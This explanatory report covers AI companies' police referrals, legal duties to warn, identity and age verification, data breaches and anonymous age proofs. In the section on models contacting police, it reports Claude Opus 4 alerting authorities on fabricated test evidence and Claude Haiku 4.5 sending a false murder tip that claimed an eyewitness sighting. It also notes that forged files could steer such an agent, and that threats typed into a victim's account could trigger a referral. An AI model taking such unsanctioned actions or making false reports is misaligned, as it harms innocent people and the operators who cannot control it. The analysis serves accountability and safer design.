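Therapists have faced the same choice for half a century. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned him and let him go, and nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. He killed her two months later. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California ruled that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. Other states have adopted versions of the rule, though some permit therapists to give a warning without requiring it.

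Canada's Supreme Court addressed a related problem in *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a case about a psychiatrist hired by a defence lawyer to examine an accused man. The court allowed disclosure of confidential information when an identifiable person or group faces a clear and imminent risk of death or serious injury.

OpenAI's current test is looser than these rules in one respect, because its reviewers can refer a user who has not mentioned a target. Reviewers also have only a transcript from someone they have never met, while a therapist can ask what a patient meant, see how he reacts and arrange another appointment. That is a reason for companies to require stronger evidence in the text than a therapist would need, or to get an expert's opinion before calling the police.

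The Tarasoff case also shows that telling the police may not be enough, since the police had already spoken to Poddar. But an AI company that contacted a possible victim directly could easily reach the wrong person or frighten someone over a piece of fiction. Police are better placed to find and warn the victim, if the company gives them the victim's name and they act on it.

The closest evidence on deterrence also comes from therapy. *Doing Their Duty* (2014), by the economist Griffin Edwards, compared American states before and after they adopted such laws and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have hidden violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients, but the study couldn't observe either directly. States that adopted a duty may also have differed in other ways, and chatbot users are not patients. Even so, it would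 be unwise to assume that more reporting always means fewer killings.

### Should the law require a report?

In February 2026, Canadian privacy law did not require companies to tell the police about troubling behaviour. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said the government was preparing several bills on AI safety and mentioned an update to the privacy law. Eby wanted a national minimum threshold for reporting, because companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds".

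American federal law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they discover, but generally does not require them to report threats of violence. It does permit them to give data to the authorities in an emergency that involves a danger of death or serious injury. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to direct suicidal users to crisis services, but does not require them to call the police. The EU goes further in Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, which requires hosting services to inform the authorities when they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is less clear whether that rule covers private chats with an AI model.

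Eby's argument for a common standard is persuasive, since a threat should be treated the same whichever chatbot someone uses. But a law that fined companies for every missed attacker and never for a needless referral would encourage them to send the police almost everything, as American law already does with abuse material. Officers would then have to search through many angry chats to find the few real plots. A better law would set a threshold for referrals, protect companies that apply it carefully and require them to publish outcomes.

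### Suicidal users

In 2025 OpenAI's reviewers could refer a user to the police for an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy, according to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. ChatGPT directed those users to professional help instead.

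Privacy is a good reason not to call the police about a user at risk, because fear of exposure could keep that person from talking at all, and they would be the one harmed. A police visit may not help much either if it ends in involuntary hospitalisation, as happened after some Gaggle alerts in Florida.

The distinction between self-harm and harm to others still largely holds. OpenAI's April 2026 account of its policy mentions the police only for harm to others. For self-harm, it describes crisis resources, alerts to the parents of teenagers in acute distress and a planned feature that lets adults choose a trusted contact. But the company did not repeat the 2025 statement as a promise. Sam Altman had also announced an exception in September 2025, saying that OpenAI would contact the authorities if a user under 18 was suicidal, harm was imminent and the company could not reach the parents.

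Some users may be a danger to both themselves and others. The Florida man who threatened his former girlfriend wrote that he would kill her and then himself. OpenAI can reasonably refer such a case to the police because of the danger to her. The decision is harder when someone who wants to die says vaguely that "everyone will be sorry". With looser criteria for violence, OpenAI may report more of these users to the police.

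### Could someone else cause a referral?

In swatting, a caller reports an invented emergency so that armed police rush to someone's home. In December 2017 Tyler Barriss phoned the police in Wichita, Kansas, from Los Angeles and claimed to be holding his family hostage. He made the call over a video game quarrel, but the address he gave belonged to Andrew Finch, who had nothing to do with it. An officer shot and killed Finch at his door. Barriss later received 20 years in prison.

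Someone could try to get the same response through an AI company. An abusive partner who can type prohibited prompts into a victim's account to get it banned could type threats instead and wait for the company to find them. This would be slower and less certain than a phone call, since the software has to flag the messages and reviewers have to believe them. But the police may trust a referral from a large company more than an anonymous call, and the attacker doesn't have to speak to anyone. OpenAI's looser test also makes the threats easier to fake, because the attacker no longer has to invent a target, a weapon and a date.

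We don't know whether anyone has done this, and nothing suggests that the referrals described above involved planted messages. The table lists some ways it could happen and the evidence that might clear the victim.

| Method | Evidence that might clear the victim |
| --- | --- |
| Typing threats into the victim's account | A login from an unfamiliar device, unless the attacker used the victim's own phone |
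| Opening an account in the victim's name | A phone number, payment card or location unconnected to the victim |
| Hiding a threat in a file the victim uploads | A log showing that the words came from the file |
| Sending police a forged screenshot of a chat | No matching conversation in the company's records |

Police may not check who wrote a message before they arrest someone for it. Cedar News' *Naples woman sues Collier sheriff* (2026) reports that a Florida woman is suing a sheriff and an investigating officer over an arrest that she says resulted from a fake text message. Her claim is unproven and involves a text message rather than a conversation with an AI. But an AI company could reduce the risk of a similar arrest by checking recent logins before every referral and telling the police how sure it is that the account's owner wrote the messages.

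### Models that contact the police themselves

In all of these cases, employees decided whether to call the police. AI agents, which can send emails and fill in web forms, could in principle contact the police themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 had sometimes tried to alert the authorities or the press in tests. The testers had given it tools, instructions to act boldly and invented evidence that its user was doing something seriously wrong. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* notes that researchers reproduced the behaviour in other models, but its author knew of no case outside research.

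Software developers were alarmed, and one wrote that he would never give the model access to his computer, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities*. The evidence in those tests was fake and the model acted on it anyway, which is a problem for anyone who thinks a model that sees a real crime should report it, as a decent employee might. A dishonest colleague could exploit this by leaving forged accounts or emails where an agent will read them. An employee who found such files could at least ask around before calling the police.

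A model has since contacted a real police force, though not to report a user. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. It claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. The model had been generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The tip went to spam, and homicide investigators never received it.

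Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes the incident in a group of unintended actions that it describes as having had minimal real-world effect. That was partly luck, because the tip went to spam for reasons the police have not explained. If it had reached a detective, it could have wasted time or thrown suspicion on a passer-by. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, more than eleven weeks after the model sent it.

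Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited it from submitting forms. A general list of prohibitions is therefore weak protection against false reports. Developers could block agents from contacting police tip lines and emergency services, or require a person to approve each message to them.

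## What risks does identity verification create for users?

A company that may ban an account or report its owner to the police has good reason to find out who the owner is. Identity verification can supply a name or an age, but someone must first collect a document, an image of the user's face or a record of their behaviour. It also identifies only the account's owner, who may not be the person typing. If an abusive partner types threats into a victim's verified account, the passport on file makes the threats look more like the victim's own.

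### What each method collects

| Method | What it uses | Who holds the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Document scan | A picture of an identity document, often with a live selfie | Usually an outside vendor, sometimes the platform |
| Face-based age estimate | A selfie or short video, without a name | A vendor, or nobody else if the software runs on the user's phone |
| Age inferred from behaviour | Chats, searches, viewing habits or times of use | The platform |
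| Payment record | Card details | The platform and the bank |

A document scan gives the most proof of identity but also reveals the most personal information, since a driving licence can show a name, face, date of birth and home address. Google tells people in Germany that they may cover any part of an identity card or passport that Google doesn't need, such as the photo and signature. Besides checking the person's age, Google may also use the document to improve its verification services and fight fraud.

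Face-based age estimates are least reliable for people near the age limit. Suppose a tool's estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of four years. A service that admits everyone who appears to be 18 or older would turn away about 31% of 20-year-olds and admit about 31% of 16-year-olds. If it admitted only people who appear to be at least 25, it would admit about 1% of 16-year-olds but turn away 89% of 20-year-olds, who would then have to show a document. EFF (2026) says these tools are also notoriously unreliable for people of colour, trans and nonbinary people, and people with disabilities.

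A company can infer age from behaviour without asking users for anything new, but it has to analyse everybody's activity. According to *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens* (Brooks, 2025), Google's software considers what people search for and which categories of YouTube videos they watch. Checking a payment card is less intrusive than checking a passport or analysing a search history, but a card is weak evidence of age because a teenager can borrow a parent's.

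### The rules at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

ChatGPT's age prediction uses signals such as general conversation topics, the times of day when someone is active and the age of the account. If the system estimates that a user may be under 18, it moves the account to a teen version that limits graphic violence and romantic roleplay, even if the user gave an adult's date of birth. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adults can leave the teen version by sending a live selfie, a government ID or both to Persona, an American verification company. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. An adult who doesn't verify their age can keep using the teen version.

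TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who objected to being misjudged and then having to hand over more personal details to correct the mistake. Still, predicting users' ages requires collecting far fewer documents than checking everyone. Suppose 90 million of 100 million users are adults and the software misclassifies 5% of them as minors. Then 4.5 million adults have a reason to send Persona a selfie or document, whereas a universal check would require it of all 90 million.

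Rules are stricter in Italy, where users must verify their age by a deadline. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* explains how to recover an account that the company deactivated because the user missed the deadline. The user verifies through Stripe, a payments company, but this doesn't remove teen protections. An adult who wants them removed must verify again with Persona, and so may have to give personal data to two companies.

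Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude and disables an account when it detects signs that the user is a minor. To regain access, the user can send a selfie or a document to Yoti, a British verification company, or share an "over 18" statement from Yoti's app. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* says that Yoti deletes the data immediately after checking the user's age and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed. Anthropic therefore learns less than OpenAI, which may receive a date of birth. However, if Anthropic's software mistakes an adult for a minor, that person loses all access to Claude until the check is complete.

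Google's protections for users it believes are under 18 include turning off personalised advertising and blocking adult-only apps. Its Gemini chatbot also applies extra content filters to signed-in minors. A user can correct a mistake with an ID or a selfie. The consequences are harsher if Google believes someone is below the minimum age for managing an account, which varies by country. According to *Update your account to meet age requirements*, Google gives that person 14 days to prove their age or set up parental supervision. If they do neither, Google disables the account and deletes its information 30 days later. An adult who misses the messages while ill or travelling could lose years of email.

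AI companies also ask some users to verify their identity. OpenAI may ask any user for a government ID and makes no exceptions. Anthropic asks some users for an ID and sometimes a live selfie, such as when they try to use certain capabilities. Persona, the verification company, holds the images, but Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that Anthropic staff can view them on Persona's platform to review an appeal. It also says that Anthropic may disclose verification data in response to a valid legal demand.

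In April 2025 OpenAI announced that organisations would need to verify themselves with a government ID to use some of its future models (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs*). Under its current rules, set out in *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI may check the business, a person's identity or both. A person can verify only one account or organisation, so a developer who used a passport to verify a former employer may be unable to verify a new company. OpenAI's staff cannot override the result or give details of why someone failed, though some users can retry or appeal.

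### Verified access for security researchers

Security researchers' requests can look like those of attackers, so all three companies now relax some safeguards for approved users. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) says the aim is to hinder legitimate work less while still stopping attackers.

An individual who wants OpenAI's trusted cyber access needs a paid account and a physical security key, a small device that prevents a thief from signing in with only a stolen password. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* says OpenAI also checks a government ID, runs know-your-customer checks like those at a bank, and considers other signals, such as the condition of the user's device. The security key protects researchers as well as OpenAI, because a thief who took over a verified account would gain the researcher's name and privileges.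 But someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may permanently lose the account.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels of access. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, which covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. Organisations can apply for permission to develop attack tools or test critical infrastructure, and Anthropic reviews applications for the highest level with the US government. Google's programme, Fairwind, launched in September 2026 with more than 650 partners, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026). It admits only organisations, and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says Google runs background checks on them. Independent researchers can therefore apply to OpenAI's or Anthropic's programme, but not to Google's.

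These programmes can also reject honest people. In a forum thread titled *“Trusted Access for Cyber” Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user who had passed Persona's check complained that OpenAI still refused access. A support representative replied that the company couldn't explain the decision and offered no retries or appeals. OpenAI now lets some people try again. It has also admitted that a technical error in its verification process removed access from some approved users, who then had to reapply with no guarantee of success. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, which seems fairer because the first decision may have been based on a blurred photograph or a weak description of their work.

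An organisation can fail verification for reasons unrelated to its honesty. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the organisation's legal environment and the risk that somebody could compel it to share its access. That is a sensible concern in a country whose government hacks dissidents, but acting on it may exclude defenders where dissidents most need them.

Approved users also have to let Anthropic retain their conversations, unless their organisation has an exemption. A theft of both a researcher's name and their notes on unfixed flaws is more dangerous than a theft of either alone, because the thief would know whom to target and what that person had found.

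### Discord: when the appeal exposed the document

Discord, a chat platform with more than 200 million monthly users, introduced age checks in Britain and Australia in 2025. k-ID supplied software that estimated a user's age from their face, and Veratad checked documents. Discord said it deleted document scans after verifying a user. But when an automated check failed, a user could ask Discord's safety team to examine a document by hand, and those documents went into the customer support system. Computing's *Discord breach sparks privacy fears* identifies this manual review as a potential point of exposure.

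Around September 20, attackers got into a third-party customer service system used by Discord, according to a lawsuit described in *Class Action Claims Discord Failed to Prevent Data Breach*. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) says that about 70,000 users may have had photos of their government IDs exposed, which a support contractor had used to review age appeals. The attackers also reached names, email and IP addresses, the last four digits of some payment cards, and messages to support staff. They tried to extort money from Discord, which refused to pay. They then posted users' data on Telegram, where 404 Media found it and confirmed with a source that it was genuine, as reported in *The Discord Hack is Every User’s Worst Nightmare*.

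Discord says a data breach exposed the IDs of 70,000 users, but the attackers claim to have more than two million ID photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. That would be nearly 30 photos per user on average, so at least one figure must be badly wrong. Either could be, since the attackers had a reason to exaggerate and Discord had a reason to choose a low estimate.

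Discord blamed its support contractor, 5CA, for the breach. In Engadget's *The company Discord blamed for its recent breach says it wasn't hacked*, 5CA said that the incident happened outside its systems and that it had never handled government IDs for Discord. It suggested that "human error" might be responsible. A user whose passport leaked therefore couldn't be sure which company had held it.

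Biometric Update's *Over-retention of age verification data has predictable result in Discord breach* reports that none of the authorities whose age rules prompted Discord's checks required or recommended storing the identity documents. Weeks before the breach, the final report of an Australian trial of age-checking technology had warned about excessive retention. Discord could have deleted each document when it closed the appeal, with little effect on its ability to check ages.

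The appeal process created much of the risk, because only users whose age the face scan misjudged had to trust another set of people, the support team, with a passport or licence. EFF says Discord has since stopped sending these documents through its general support system. Companies that promise to delete documents after an automated check should apply the same limit to appeals, which often collect the most sensitive evidence.

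### Tea: a list of women

Tea was an American app where women shared warnings about men they had dated. To keep men out, it required each new member to send a selfie and, in its early days, a photo of an identity document. The company promised to delete these pictures after checking them.

In July 2025, soon after Tea reached the top of Apple's download charts, users of the message board 4chan found a store of its images that anyone could open without a password. Of the about 72,000 images, 13,000 were selfies and identity documents submitted for verification, and the rest came from posts, comments and messages. Tea said the images belonged to women who had joined before February 2024, and that it had kept old data to comply with law enforcement requirements on preventing cyberbullying.

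Days later, 404 Media reported that a security researcher had been able to read more than 1.1 million private messages, some of them only a week old. Women had written about abortions and unfaithful partners, and some had included phone numbers. Many had joined under invented names, but details in the messages made some of them easy to identify.

Other people used the leaked pictures to humiliate the women. Someone built a website where visitors saw two selfies at a time and chose the more attractive woman, then published lists of the highest and lowest ranked. Others posted what they said were maps of where Tea's users lived.

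Discord's attackers wanted money, and an ID from Discord revealed little about its owner's opinions. A picture from Tea's verification files, however, showed that a woman had joined an app for warning others about men, which was enough to make her a target for men who hated the app. A leaked licence with a home address was especially dangerous for members who had joined because they feared a particular man.

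Tea needed some way to keep men out, since a man could otherwise have read the warnings about himself and retaliated, but this did not require keeping the selfies for more than a year after checking them.

### The dispute over Persona

Discord tested Persona's verification software on a small number of users for less than a month in early 2026. That February, researchers announced that they had found nearly 2,500 of Persona's files on an open server connected to FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) describes the files as front-end code, the part of a program that runs on a user's device.

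The code described 269 possible checks. Persona's software could compare a face with watchlists, look for a name on lists of politically exposed people such as officials, and search for bad press in 14 categories, including terrorism and espionage. It could also give people risk scores. The researchers said some files referred to tagging reports with the codenames of active intelligence programmes.

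They inferred that the server belonged to a government verification system, and one of them suggested connections to ICE and the data company Palantir. A venture firm belonging to Palantir co-founder Peter Thiel had invested in Persona. But two companies can share an investor without sharing data, and the existence of code for a watchlist check does not show that anyone ran it on a Discord user. Gioino does not mention any leaked user records.

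Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, replied that the files were an uncompressed version of code already on every user's device. He said the 269 checks were options and that a social network checking ages would not need the same ones as an employer checking a job applicant. He denied any relationship with ICE or Palantir but confirmed that Persona was seeking FedRAMP approval for its work on employee verification. He also said the accusations had led to threats against his staff.

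Song's explanation is plausible, and nothing in the reported files contradicts it, but users still cannot see which checks a company has switched on. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's age check as matching a face and reading a date of birth, while its security researchers undergo know-your-customer checks. An independent auditor could compare these descriptions with Persona's records of the checks it ran.

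A narrower criticism of Persona's data handling has better support. According to EFF, Discord later required face-based age estimation to take place entirely on the user's device and said that Persona "did not meet that bar". Song told Gioino that Persona deletes data immediately after a check, but Discord had told British users that their data might be kept for up to seven days. Both statements could be true if seven days was only an upper limit.

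### Who loses most when an account has a name

Most people would lose little if a chatbot company knew their name. The risk is much greater for dissidents, because a government that can already subpoena their email address could also subpoena their identity document if the company kept it. EFF also worries about users whose documents are never handed over. They may write less freely or leave if they fear their words could be traced to a government ID, even if the company stores the two separately.

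Survivors of abuse may have changed their names or moved, and a licence shows both the new name and the new address. Some left home without their documents, or have a former partner who still holds them, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic accepts a temporary paper ID. OpenAI also lets each person verify only one account. A controlling man could therefore use his partner's passport to verify his own account and leave her unable to verify hers, though a live selfie makes this much harder.

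Many people have no government ID, and others, including some trans people, no longer look like the photo on theirs. If they fail an identity check, how much they lose depends on what the check controls. An adult who can't verify their age with OpenAI can still use the teen version of ChatGPT, but an adult Anthropic mistakes for a minor may lose access to Claude completely.

### The case for verification

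Bans are easy to evade when a new account requires only an email address. The Tumbler Ridge attacker, for example, had a second ChatGPT account. If each account needed a different person's document and face, a spammer who wanted 1,000 accounts would have to recruit, deceive or impersonate 1,000 people. Documents stolen in breaches like Discord's would help, but OpenAI and Anthropic reject scans and photocopies and can ask for a live selfie.

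Identity verification makes bans harder to evade, even for people banned by mistake. At present, they can often open another account, which is a poor remedy but better than nothing. A company that ties bans to identities removes this option, so it owes its users a much better appeal process than most have had.

Protecting minors is harder without checking users' ages. A chatbot company that knows nothing about its users' ages must either treat adults as children or give children the adult version. Predicting age from behaviour and asking for proof only when an adult objects to being treated as a minor is a reasonable compromise, provided that checking the proof does not create another store of passports.

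Verification can also make strict safeguards more tolerable. A company can refuse most requests for working attack code if verified defenders can still get it. The benefit is large and relatively few people need this access, so the case for checking identity is stronger here than for ordinary conversation.

### How to prove an age without a name

A service that only needs to know whether a user is an adult doesn't need the user's name. In the early 1980s the cryptographer David Chaum invented blind signatures, which let an issuer sign a number without seeing it. This is like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the sheet inside.

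The issuer, such as a government office, publishes two numbers, $n$ and $e$, and keeps a third, $d$, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power $e$, raising the result to the power $d$, and taking the remainder after dividing by $n$ gives back the original number. The issuer uses these numbers only for people over 18.

1. The user shows the issuer an identity document, and the issuer confirms that the user is an adult.
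2. The user's phone picks a random token, $m$, and another random number, $r$, to disguise it. It sends the issuer $m r^e$.
3. The issuer signs this by raising it to the power $d$, without learning $m$:

$$(m r^e)^d \equiv m^d r \pmod n$$

4. The phone divides the result by $r$, which leaves the signature $s = m^d$.
5. The phone sends $m$ and $s$ to the service, which checks that $s^e$ equals $m$. Only the issuer could have made such a signature, so the service knows that the token came from an adult.

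For example, suppose $n = 33$, $e = 3$ and $d = 7$, and the phone picks $m = 5$ and $r = 2$. It sends $5 \times 2^3 = 40$, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33. The issuer raises 7 to the seventh power and returns the remainder, 28. The phone divides 28 by 2 and gets 14. The service calculates $14^3 = 2{,}744$, which leaves a remainder of 5 and matches the token.

The issuer saw 7 and 28, and the service saw 5 and 14. Other tokens, with different values of $r$, could also have produced the 7, so the issuer and the service cannot match their records even if they cooperate. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and scramble the token with a one-way function before signing. Without that function, anyone could pick a signature and calculate a token to fit it.

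The service has to record each token so that nobody can use it twice, so the phone needs a supply of them. With a more recent method, the zero-knowledge proof, the phone needs only one signed credential. The phone proves to each service that the birth date on the credential is at least 18 years ago, without revealing the date or the signature.

With either method, the service can still learn other details about a user, such as an IP address or a payment card. A banned adult can also return with a fresh proof. To prevent this, the phone could also generate a code from the credential and the service's name. The code would be the same each time the person joined that service but different on every other service, so the service could ban the code without knowing whose it was.

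### What anonymous proofs leave unsolved

The issuer still sees the document and could keep a copy, so users need to trust the issuer, and services need to decide which issuers to accept. A dishonest issuer could also sign each person's tokens with a different key and later use the keys to tell people apart. Users can prevent this only by checking that everyone's tokens are signed with the same published key.

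Anonymous proofs also do nothing for people who have no document to show the issuer, and they may exclude people without a suitable phone.

Lending credentials is harder to stop when nobody can trace the lender. If a country gave 30 tokens to each of its 40 million adults, and one adult in 100 gave all of theirs away, 12 million tokens would be in circulation, or three for each of the country's 4 million teenagers. An issuer can prevent copying by tying each credential to a secure chip in one phone, but an older brother could still hand over his phone.

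Some laws require companies to keep the records that anonymous proofs are meant to avoid. American banks, for example, have to keep a customer's identifying details for five years after the account closes. Google says it keeps card details from age checks for as long as laws and regulations require. Legislators who want private age checks have to let a company prove that its system works instead of requiring it to keep evidence about each user.

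The European Commission published a prototype of an age-verification app in July 2025 and began testing it with Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain. The app stores signed statements that its owner is over 18. Its designers recommended issuing 30 at a time and using each only once, so that websites could not use them to track a person. This protects privacy less than a blind signature would, because an issuer that kept copies of the statements could help a website identify the user. The designers planned to add zero-knowledge proofs.

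In April 2026, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said the app was technically ready. Within days, security consultant Paul Moore showed that someone with access to a phone's files could set a new PIN and use the owner's proof of age, which would make that proof easier to lend or steal. EU countries are due to offer their citizens a broader digital identity wallet by the end of 2026.

AI companies would have to accept such proofs before their users could benefit. Google already accepts digital IDs for age checks in some regions, and Anthropic accepts the "over 18" statement from Yoti's app. OpenAI's age check still relies on a selfie or a government ID.
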